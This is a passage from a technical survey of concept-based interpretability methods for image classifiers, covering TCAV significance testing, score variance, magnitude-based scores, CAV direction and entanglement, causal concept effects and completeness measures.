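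The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a common way to control this rate. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 200 candidates and a 5% rate, the threshold is 0.00025 for the smallest p-value, 0.0005 for the second and 0.005 for the twentieth. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then keeps the candidate it belongs to and all those earlier in the order. The cutoff is more lenient when more candidates have strong evidence.

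Janik and Sankaran found that this procedure is poorly suited to TCAV scores. For some directions, every photo in the class has a positive sensitivity, so the p-value is zero no matter how small the sensitivities are. They therefore used the standard deviation of the sensitivities, which takes their size into account, and a related method for controlling false discoveries.

One test of this method used a small network that sorts points in a square into three classes, and screened 500 random directions for each class. For the two classes with a mostly straight, horizontal boundary, the selected directions ran mainly up and down, across that boundary. For the third class, a circle in the middle, they pointed many ways. The same candidates gave different and sensible results for different classes. However, the network had only 20 hidden units, and a random direction in a real classifier would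 have no obvious name.

An analyst can also reduce the number of tests by removing poor candidates first. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues extract 7 to 20 concepts per class. They drop a concept if its image patches have an average similarity below 0.5, and merge two concepts if their CAVs have a cosine similarity above 0.85. This leaves 4 to 12 concepts per class. The remaining concepts still need testing, as do phrases from a language model after filtering.

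Filtering before the test can also remove concepts that matter. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021) adapted ACE's rules on cluster size to heart scans. Only 8 of the 18 clusters the rules selected received usable TCAV scores, while 25 clusters the rules rejected received significant scores. Some of these 25 may have passed by chance, but the result suggests that a cluster's size is a poor guide to its importance. The rules did help remove clusters that came from a single patient.

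### How much the scores vary between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much CAVs and TCAV scores vary with the choice of random photos, and how to reduce this variation. In their example, an analyst gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and so could reach opposite conclusions about whether a concept supports the class.

Their analysis covers the usual case, where concept photos are scarce and random photos are plentiful. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photos. The sensitivity of each class photo is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

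The variance of the TCAV score can level off instead, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If a zebra photo has a sensitivity of about 0.2, then with enough random photos the variation between runs becomes small compared with 0.2, and the photo counts as positive every time. But if a photo's sensitivity converges to exactly zero, even a tiny variation decides its sign, so it keeps flipping between runs. Such photos flip together when their gradients are similar. If 20 out of 100 zebra photos flip as a group, the score moves by 0.2, however many random photos are used.

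Wenkmann and Garreau tested the theory on networks for images, text, tables and image-text pairs. Their main image experiments used ResNet-50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs for each value, drawing the random photos from a pool of 1,000. They repeated all of this ten times. The table shows the curves they fitted for one layer and the curves' values at the smallest and largest N.

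| Quantity | Fitted variance | N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| TCAV score | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |

According to the second curve, even an unlimited supply of random photos would leave the score with a variance of 0.0013, or a standard deviation of about 0.04. The CAV's curve also has a constant term, which the theory doesn't predict. Computing the CAV more simply, as the average activation of the concept photos minus that of the random photos, made this term much smaller (0.0106).

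Averaging the score over s independent runs divides its variance by s. An analyst with 2,000 random photos will therefore usually get a more stable score by averaging 40 runs of 50 photos each than by doing one run with all 2,000.

For ranking concepts by TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of random photos each. For uses that need a stable direction, such as steering a network's activations, they recommend the difference of averages and as many random photos per run as is practical. Computing the difference of averages is about 46 times faster than fitting a linear classifier, according to earlier work they cite.

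The numbers depend on the network, the layer and the software settings, so an analyst has to check them for each new case. Using more concept photos also made the CAVs more stable, but its effect on the scores was less predictable. The study measured stability rather than correctness. The significance test does too, because every run uses the same concept photos. If all the striped photos happen to show fabric, all 500 runs will repeat the same mistake.

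### Small effects that pass the test

Averaging many runs makes the score more precise, but it also allows very small effects to pass the test. Suppose a candidate has an average score of 0.52 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

t = (0.52 − 0.5) / (0.1 / √500) ≈ 4.5

The p-value is about 0.00001, low enough to pass the correction for 200 candidates. Yet a small step towards the concept raises the logit for only 52% of the photos, so the concept may hardly matter. With 20 runs and the same average and standard deviation, t would be about 0.9 and the candidate would fail. Whether a weak concept passes therefore depends partly on the number of runs. Requiring a minimum distance from 0.5, as well as significance, avoids this problem.

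An unimportant concept can still score far from 0.5, because the score doesn't reflect the size of each sensitivity. Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that classifies bars as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, but colour was irrelevant to the task, and the network classified every test image correctly. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but colour still passed the significance test in two of the network's three layers.

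### Scores that use the size of the effect

To address this, Schrouff and colleagues developed Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). It compares a photo's activations, a, with a baseline, a′, that stands for the absence of information, such as the activations for a black image. For a CAV v of length 1,

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × [average sensitivity on the straight path from a′ to a]

The first factor is how far the photo lies from the baseline in the direction of the concept. The second is how fast the class's output rises along the CAV, averaged over the path instead of measured only at its end.

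One possible baseline is the photo's own activations with some of the concept subtracted. ICS is then the difference between the two outputs. If the probability of "zebra" is 0.9 for the photo and 0.3 after subtracting three units of "striped", the average sensitivity is 0.2 per unit and ICS is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Ordinary sensitivity, which is local, could miss this effect if the probability has levelled off near 0.9.

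Averaging ICS over photos gives a score for the class. Schrouff and colleagues compared this class score with TCAV on 100 basketball photos, using the EfficientNet-B3 network.

| Concept | TCAV score | Result with ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | largest effect |
| Hoop | 1 | second |
| Floor and jersey | 1 | smaller effects |
| Perceived race | 0.91 | no different from chance |
| Perceived gender | 0.85 | no different from chance |

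TCAV could not rank the four concepts related to the game, while ICS separated them and gave no sign that race or gender mattered. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased. ACE ranked jerseys above the ball for the same class, but it was run on a different network with different example images, so the two rankings need not conflict.

They also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with the class-level results, and 82% with both the class-level results and ICS scores for each image. Many of the images were unusual, which may explain why the class-level results alone didn't help.

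In large networks, using few concept photos could push ICS values close to zero, even for concepts that should have mattered. Adding altered copies of the photos, for instance with flips or changes in brightness, improved the results for most layers.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), the variant that Astolfi and colleagues used to evaluate generated images, also measures the size of a concept's contribution to the logit. It first calculates how much each activation contributes, using a path from a baseline of zeros. It then adds up the positive contributions, giving more weight to activations that are typical of the concept and to the parts of the photo where the concept appears. The result for each photo is a number between 0 and 1.

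De Santis and colleagues tested the method in a variation on the caption experiment. They trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, each with a different share of training photos (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) that had a coloured square with the letter C, T or Z at a random position. They then added the wrong letter to new photos. If a network's accuracy dropped, it must have relied on the letters.

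As the share of marked training photos rose, accuracy fell, most quickly for cucumbers. Visual-TCAV's values for the cucumber and the "T" that appeared with it closely followed this change. In the networks trained with letters, TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the letters, so it couldn't show which mattered more.

The network trained only on marked photos labelled an image "zebra" whenever it had no C or T, whether or not it had a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z a value near zero. But the network was relying on the absence of C and T, which a method that counts only positive contributions can't list as a concept.

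The two kinds of score can therefore produce different rankings. A concept that raises the logit slightly in every photo gets a TCAV score of 1 but a low value from a method that measures size. Such a method also gives a low value to a concept that is barely present, even if the classifier would respond strongly to more of it. For concepts that appear only in some photos of a class, such as pews in churches, De Santis and colleagues average over only the photos that contain them. A rare concept can then rank high, which is useful for finding faults but doesn't show how often the concept matters. De Santis and colleagues also warn against adding up the values, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

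### Sensitivity is not specificity

A high score for one class doesn't make a concept specific to that class. *FastCAV* tested four colours and found that red was the most important for both "ladybug" and "fire engine", so red can't explain how the classifier tells the two apart.

The scores below are invented to show how an analyst could check for this. The margin is the zebra score minus the average of the other two.

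| Concept | Zebra | Tiger | Horse | Margin for zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Grass | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Hooves | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Grass ranks second by zebra score alone, but last by margin, because it scores equally for all three classes, giving it a margin of zero. A developer may still want to know that the classifier responds to grass.

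A stricter margin would subtract the highest of the other scores instead of the average. Stripes would then get only 0.05, because the tiger scores almost as high as the zebra, and hooves would get −0.05, because the horse scores slightly higher. An analyst who kept only concepts with a large strict margin would discard both, although stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse and hooves distinguish it from a tiger. It is therefore better to report the margin against each similar class separately.

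How specific a concept looks also depends on which classes are compared. Few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have hooves, so hooves would look highly specific to zebras in comparison with the average class, but a comparison with horses shows that they aren't. To test a margin between two classes, the analyst can use the same CAV for both in each run, subtract one score from the other, and check whether the differences are consistently above zero.

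Relative TCAV compares concepts rather than classes, so it doesn't identify which concepts are specific to a class. For example, a high score for stripes relative to dots in the zebra class doesn't show whether stripes matter less for the tiger class.

### Comparing two classes on the same photo

The simple margin compares scores from different photos, with the zebra score taken from photos of zebras and the horse score from photos of horses. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, instead measure how a concept affects both classes' logits for the same photo. They explain the difference between the two logits, which determines which of the two classes the classifier prefers.

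Suppose that in a photo of a beagle, "floppy ears" adds 2.0 to the beagle logit and 1.8 to the logit for the English foxhound, a similar breed, so it contributes only 0.2 to the difference. If "short legs" adds 0.5 to the beagle logit and takes 0.4 from the foxhound logit, it contributes 0.9. An ordinary ranking for "beagle" would put the ears first, but the legs do more to separate the breeds. Visser and colleagues report the effect on each logit as well as the difference, because the difference alone doesn't show that the ears are evidence for both breeds while the legs favour the beagle and count against the foxhound. Other concepts affect only one of the logits.

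Visser and colleagues extracted ten concepts from beagle images by factorising activations, as CRAFT does, and calculated their contributions with the same path-based method as ICS. One concept was important for "beagle" overall but mattered much less in the comparison with foxhounds. Another favoured the foxhound, so a reader of the ordinary beagle ranking would have mistaken it for evidence of a beagle. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

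In a test of the rankings on 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations changed the difference between the logits more than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the other class.

A further experiment compared 12 classes with increasingly different alternatives. For similar classes, such as beagle and foxhound, removing the top concepts also changed how strongly the network favoured dogs over everything else, so even the concepts that best separated the two breeds partly represented dogs in general. The effect became more specific as the second class became less similar to the first.

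The method can use only the concepts it is given. Visser and colleagues took theirs from images of the first class, so a feature found only in foxhounds might be missing. They suggest using a shared set of concepts for all classes, such as one from a sparse autoencoder. They also advise against relying on the exact values, because the factorisation loses some information.

### Candidates that add nothing to the others

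Concepts can also overlap within a class. Dogs often carry sticks, so a classifier's "dog" score may be higher for images with sticks, even if the stick adds nothing once the tail and paws are visible. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, use this example to distinguish whether the class score is statistically related to a concept at all from whether it is still related when the amounts of all the other concepts are known. "Stick" could be related to the "dog" score in the first sense but not the second.

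Both tests check for a relationship across images instead of moving the activations along a CAV, and the two approaches can give different results. Teneggi and Sulam show that a concept can be related to a linear classifier's score even when its direction is at right angles to the classifier's weights, which would make its sensitivity zero. This can happen when the concept tends to occur with something the classifier uses.

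Their tests track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the concept and the score are related, with new data deciding each bet. If they are unrelated, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so reaching 20 counts as significant at the 5% level.

Concepts can also be ranked by the number of bets it takes for the wealth to pass 20. If the wealth grows by 10% per bet, it passes 20 after 32 bets, but at 2% per bet it takes 152. Concepts with a stronger relationship to the score therefore tend to pass sooner. Teneggi and Sulam also control the false discovery rate when they test several concepts.

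The answer to the second question depends on which other concepts are in the set. "Stick" fails only because the set also includes "tail" and "paws", which account for the score. If the analyst had left them out, "stick" might pass and appear in the explanation as important to the prediction of "dog".

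## When a concept vector does not represent its concept

Every test and ranking described so far assumes that a CAV labelled "striped" represents stripes. If it represents something else, or stripes mixed with something else, its TCAV score can be stable, significant and specific to zebras without correctly measuring the influence of stripes on the classifier.

*Explaining Explainability* studies three reasons why a CAV may not match its label: it can change from layer to layer, share a direction with a related concept, or encode a position in the image. To compare CAVs with a known answer, the researchers created Elements, a collection of artificial images. Each image contains four objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and one image can belong to several classes. A network must recognise these properties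 to classify the images accurately, and the one the researchers trained was 99.98% accurate on new images.

### One concept in different layers

An analyst fits a separate CAV for a concept in each layer. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ from the two layers have the same effect on the network only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

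for every image. This is possible if f is linear, but most image classifiers contain units that replace negative numbers with zero. If v₁ adds 1 to an activation of 3, the unit's output rises from 3 to 4. If it adds 1 to an activation of −5, the output is zero both before and after. The same step therefore has different effects on different photos, and no single v₂ can match them all. The researchers prove that a smooth f can satisfy the equation only if it is a linear function plus one that repeats itself exactly along v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

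In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" from two layers matched each other better than random directions did, but even a v₂ optimised to match v₁ didn't do so exactly. Images generated to strongly activate the "car" CAVs showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones, so the CAVs may represent different aspects of the concept.

As a result, TCAV scores from different layers can contradict one another. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although linear classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy at both. In the ResNet-50, stripes influenced "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

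Such conflicts occur in a minority of cases. The researchers checked whether each layer's score was above or below the average for random CAVs. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 23% of the pairs of concept and class in Elements, and for 14% of the 96 pairs tested on ImageNet. The layers were evenly split for 5.5% of pairs in Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet. Testing only one layer can't reveal these conflicts, so the researchers recommend computing CAVs in several layers.

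### Concepts that share a direction

The researchers call two concepts entangled when the CAV for one also responds to the other. They trained networks on three versions of Elements that differed only in how strongly red was associated with triangles, then measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for red and triangle.

| Rule for the training images | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
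| Every combination is equally likely | no positive association |
| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | slightly positive |
| All triangles are red, and nothing else is | almost as high as for two CAVs of the same concept |

Under the third rule, the network had no reason to represent the two concepts separately, because each always indicated the other.

Even the weaker association affected the scores. The class "striped triangles" has nothing to do with colour, and with the first network only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers, but with the second, "red" scored high too. The researchers think the second network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. It therefore didn't need red, but red could still have raised the logit, since every red object in its training images was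 a triangle. Testing the network on striped red squares would be a more direct way to check whether it used red.

Concepts that exclude each other can also be entangled. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAV for red pointed partly away from blue and green. It therefore represented "not blue" and "not green" as well as red, so red could get a high score partly because blue lowers the logit. The effect was weaker with six colours than with three, and the researchers expect such mutually exclusive groups to be rare in natural photos.

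On ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example photos of hedges also showed a path or road, which may explain why "hedge" was on the list. If two concepts overlap, a high score for one may be due to the other, so the recommended check is to compute the similarities between all the CAVs in a concept set and compare them with what one would expect.

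### Where in the image the concept appears

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate weight vector for each position in the image. The length of each vector indicates how much that position can contribute to the sensitivity. The researchers call these lengths spatial norms and recommend plotting them as a map.

When the example images had stripes only on the left, the CAV's norms were large on the left and close to zero on the right. The CAV therefore represented "stripes on the left", even if it was labelled only "striped". When the stripes could appear anywhere, each CAV's norms still varied across the image, but their average over 30 CAVs trained with different random images was nearly uniform.

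An analyst can also use this position dependence deliberately. The researchers trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and fitted separate CAVs for stripes on each side. For that class, the left-hand CAV scored high while the right-hand one often did no better than chance, correctly showing that position mattered to the network. They also found some evidence of position-dependent CAVs in a vision transformer, although spatial norms can't be used to map them in that model.

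### Changing the negative images

The researchers applied all three checks to a ResNet-50 that they had trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. The concepts included signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular streaks, and three features that should be irrelevant: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 example images.

With random skin images as negatives, the linear classifiers recognised the medical signs with only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. However, the new CAVs failed the similarity check, because CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity with only one other CAV, the one for "irregular vascular structures". The researchers suspect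 this happened because both used the same negatives. If none of the negatives shows vascular structures, both CAVs can separate the images partly by whether these structures are visible.

The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores looked convincing. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular signs scored high for melanoma with both kinds of negatives, as a dermatologist would expect. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the network works much like a human expert.

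The CAVs for the irrelevant features were more accurate, at 80–90%. The one for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the image, so the researchers added flipped copies of the examples. This raised its accuracy but hardly changed its spatial norms. For rulers, the measured influence on the melanoma prediction was positive at one layer and negative at another, although the accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers therefore couldn't establish whether the network relied on rulers, which a developer would need to know before using the network.

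Negatives that lack the concept aren't always easier to separate from the concept examples than random images are. *FastCAV* got lower accuracy with such negatives on chest x-rays, using labels that software had extracted from radiology reports.

### Why a good separator can point the wrong way

Analysts often judge a CAV by how accurately its linear classifier separates the concept images from the negatives. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) shows that a classifier can separate them accurately even if its weights point away from the direction in which the concept varies.

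Suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged, so the correct direction for "striped" is (1, 0). Brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, raises both activations equally.

| Photo | Activations | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Plain, bright | (4, 4) | 0 |
| Striped, dark | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Striped, bright | (5, 4) | 1 |

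The first activation alone does not reliably indicate stripes, because it is 4 for the plain bright photo and only 2 for the striped dark one. Subtracting the second activation cancels out the brightness, so a linear classifier with weights (1, −1) separates the photos perfectly. However, this direction is 45 degrees away from (1, 0), the direction that corresponds to adding stripes. Moving along it also lowers the second activation, which adding stripes would not do.

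The error can reverse a TCAV score. If the logit for a class is a₁ + 2a₂, adding stripes raises it by 1. But the sensitivity along the concept vector (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1 for every photo, so the TCAV score is 0 and stripes appear to count against the class.

Brightness acts here as correlated noise, meaning variation unrelated to the concept that affects both activations together. Pahde and colleagues work out how far such noise tilts the best separating direction. If the first weight is 1, the second weight that leaves the least noise is

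w₂ = −(covariance of the noise in the two activations) / (variance of the noise in the second)

In the table, the noise is identical in both activations, so w₂ is −1. If brightness accounted for only half of the variance in the second activation and the rest was independent, w₂ would be −0.5. With no correlation, w₂ would be 0 and the classifier would point in the correct direction. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), two common ways of fitting a CAV, both favour the tilted direction. A real layer has thousands of activations that respond to many unrelated features, so some tilt is likely.

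The scale of the activations can also distort a CAV. If one activation is multiplied by 1,000, the concept's effect on it becomes 1,000 times larger, but logistic regression needs a weight only a thousandth as large to make the same prediction. Rescaling the activations before fitting the CAV reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often skip this step.

### Using averages instead of a classifier

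Pahde and colleagues propose predicting each activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. They call the result a pattern-based CAV. When an image either has the concept or doesn't, this CAV is the difference between the average activations of images with the concept and those without it, which Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for its stability.

For the four photos in the table, the averages are (3.5, 2.5) with stripes and (2.5, 2.5) without, so the difference is (1, 0), which is the correct direction. But as a classifier, with a threshold halfway between the averages, this direction gets only two of the four photos right, which is no better than chance. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable test of whether a CAV has the correct direction, since a CAV with the wrong direction can have perfect accuracy.

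To test the method on real networks, Pahde and colleagues added known features to images, such as a timestamp on photos of skin lesions. They took the resulting change in a photo's activations as the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than SVM-based ones at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, although the SVMs separated the images better. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern-based method, because averaging the changes over many photos gives a difference of averages, as that method does.

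One test of TCAV scores used artificial images of birds in which a single part, such as the wings or beak, defined each class. The networks had to use that part, so its score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores of exactly 0 or 1 in all three networks tested. Classifier-based CAVs did so only in a ResNet-18, and that result may be weak evidence because a ResNet's last layers can force every score to 0 or 1. The measure also counted only the distance from 0.5, so a score on the wrong side of 0.5 could count as a success.

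In a more practical test, Pahde and colleagues used the CAVs to correct networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp. They retrained the networks with a penalty for sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV, which should work better the more accurate the CAV's direction is. In VGG16, the share of a heatmap's relevance that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 55% with the SVM CAV. In a ResNet-18, accuracy on images with the timestamp rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based CAV and to 59% with the SVM CAV. But with the pattern-based CAV, accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%, so the correction probably removed some useful information too.

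Pahde and colleagues still consider an ordinary classifier the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present, for example in a bottleneck model.

*FastCAV* uses almost the same calculation, mainly for speed. It takes the direction from the average of all the activations, with and without the concept, to the average for the concept images. This is the same direction as the difference between the averages for images with and without the concept. FastCAV was 46 times as fast as an SVM on average, and 64 times as fast at best. For one large vision transformer, computing a CAV took 6 seconds instead of about 300.

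FastCAV's directions also changed less than the SVM's when the random images changed. In a ResNet-50, the average similarity between repeated CAVs was 0.82 for FastCAV and 0.40 for the SVM. Across the networks tested, the average similarity between the two methods' CAVs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. The two methods gave much the same explanations overall, but angles this large can change the sign of a weak sensitivity.

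The developers show that the two methods agree if the activations in each set have the same spread in every direction and nearly all the images influence where the SVM places its boundary. The first assumption often fails because correlated noise makes the spread uneven. In one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM recognised a concept with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with only 55%. The developers treat this as a failure, which is fair if the aim is to detect the concept, but the striped photos show that low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. The two methods' accuracy differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

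### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

Both kinds of CAV assume that a single direction can represent the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a case where this fails. A network separates tigers, zebras, lions and cows into four clusters. Tigers and zebras have stripes, but the network was trained to recognise animals, so it need not put the two striped clusters on the same side of a linear boundary, apart from the lions and cows.

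Suppose the clusters lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. The difference between the striped and plain averages doesn't give a direction either, because both averages are (0, 0).

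Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, called a concept activation region (CAR). They measure how close a photo's activations are to those of each example, using a function that decreases with distance. They then subtract the average closeness to the plain examples from the average closeness to the striped ones. The result is positive near the tigers and zebras and negative near the lions and cows. In practice, they use an SVM with a curved boundary, which works similarly but needs only some of the examples.

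On handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photos, the curved classifiers recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than linear ones, especially in later layers. A curved boundary has no single direction, so the usual TCAV score can't be computed. Its replacement, TCAR, is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of each class's examples that people had labelled with the concept.

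| Data | Correlation with TCAR | Correlation with TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV, which, for instance, linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black. But their comparison is based on how often a concept is present, while TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the prediction. Asphalt appears in almost every photo of a police van, so it would get a high TCAR score even if the classifier ignored it. CARs are therefore better evidence that a network encodes a concept than that it uses the concept.

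### When the example images share something else

None of these methods can correct for badly chosen example images. Suppose stripes raise a layer's first activation by 1 and an outdoor setting raises the second by 1. If 90% of the striped photos show outdoor scenes but only 30% of the random photos do, the difference between the two sets' average activations is (1, 0.6), so the "striped" CAV also points partly in the "outdoors" direction. If the network recognises some class purely by its outdoor setting, every photo of that class will have a positive sensitivity to "striped".

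The outdoor setting is a confounder, a second feature that varies along with the concept. Here a linear classifier may do better than the difference of averages, because the indoor striped photos and the outdoor random ones show that the second activation predicts stripes less reliably. But if all the striped photos are outdoors and none of the random ones are, the examples give no way to separate the two features. The analyst then needs different photos, such as indoor striped objects or random outdoor scenes. Storås and colleagues, for example, balanced the number of surgical instruments in their two sets of images.

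Confounding is usually accidental, but Brown and Kvinge have shown that someone can also alter concept images so that an irrelevant concept appears important.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, demonstrate the problem with a network that classifies bars as horizontal or vertical, like the one that Schrouff and colleagues later tested. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour, since changing a bar's colour didn't change the prediction, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation caused the high score. If the green examples were mostly vertical bars, the "green" CAV would have pointed partly towards "vertical". When Goyal and colleagues balanced the colours,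 TCAV correctly found colour unimportant.

They propose measuring the effect of the concept by changing it in the images:

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]

Here f is the classifier's output and E is the average over images. The term "do" means adding or removing the concept while leaving everything else unchanged, instead of comparing photos that happen to differ. For example, if bicycles often appear with cars in the training photos, one would edit out the cars and see whether the "bicycle" output changes. CaCE was zero for the coloured bars.

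Changing only one concept is easy in images of coloured bars but hard in photos. Testing whether a classifier associates doctors with men would require pictures of male and female doctors with the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. They warn that the generator, like any other model, can learn correlations and so add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. The definition also assumes that a concept can change without affecting the others, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

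Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, and later work, such as Rahman and colleagues' audit of skin cancer classifiers, uses them in a similar way. This kind of test doesn't need a CAV, so a misdirected vector can't affect it. The results can still be misleading if an edit changes more than the intended concept.

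## Testing whether a concept set accounts for the classifier's predictions

An analyst may find ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still not know how the classifier reaches its predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection to both TCAV and ACE, which score concepts one at a time. The analyst has to test the set as a whole to find out whether something is missing.

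### Completeness

Yeh and colleagues measure completeness by how well they can recover the classifier's predictions from the concepts alone. They score how strongly each concept is present at each position in a photo by multiplying the activations there by the concept's vector. They set low scores to zero, because a low score indicates only that the concept is absent. They train a small network to turn the scores back into activations, then pass these rebuilt activations through the rest of the classifier and measure its accuracy.

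completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

Suppose a classifier with ten equally common classes is right 90% of the time, and 70% of the time when its activations are rebuilt from the concepts. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The completeness is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so the concepts recover three quarters of the classifier's above-chance accuracy.

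Yeh and colleagues reuse the classifier's later layers instead of training a new network to predict the class directly from the concepts. They do this so that the score depends on the classifier they want to explain, and it also means training takes less computation. However, they measure both accuracies against the correct labels, not the classifier's predictions. A concept set could therefore score 1 even if the predictions made from it are wrong on different photos than the classifier's, which is a drawback for an analyst who wants to explain the classifier's mistakes.

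Omitting one concept can reduce a set's completeness from 1 to 0. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when an odd number of three features is present, and each feature appears independently in half of the images. Knowing whether two of the features are present allows no better than a guess at the output, so a set of two has a completeness of 0, while the full set has a completeness of 1. TCAV might miss all three features, since adding any one of them changes "no" to "yes" as often as it changes "yes" to "no".

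If the score is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* suggests labelling more concepts that might be relevant. The score doesn't indicate which concept is missing, so the analyst still has to guess.

Completeness also doesn't establish that the classifier uses the concepts. The simplest example has one yes-or-no concept and two classes, a case for which *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula that requires no trained mapping. Suppose half of the photos show stripes, and the classifier labels 90% of the striped photos and 20% of the others "zebra". Guessing "zebra" only for the striped photos matches the classifier on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of the photos. If grass appeared in exactly the striped photos, guessing from grass would match the classifier equally often, even if the classifier ignored grass.

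### Dividing the score among the concepts

Yeh and colleagues then divide the completeness score among the concepts with a method they call ConceptSHAP. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. For a set of m concepts, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = sum over all S of [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

Here η is completeness, S is any subset of the other concepts (possibly empty), and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The result is the completeness that concept i adds, averaged over every order of adding the concepts.

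Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.50, hooves alone have 0.35, and the two together have 0.75.

| Order | Added by stripes | Added by hooves |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes first | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hooves first | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The shares add up to 0.75, the completeness of the pair. Interchangeable concepts get equal shares, and a concept that never adds anything gets zero. Shapley values are the only division that has these properties and also gives each concept a share of the sum of two completeness scores equal to the sum of its shares of each. In the example with the odd number of features, each feature gets one third.

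Each added concept doubles the number of possible selections. Ten concepts give 1,024 selections, but 53 give about nine quadrillion, so larger sets require an approximation.

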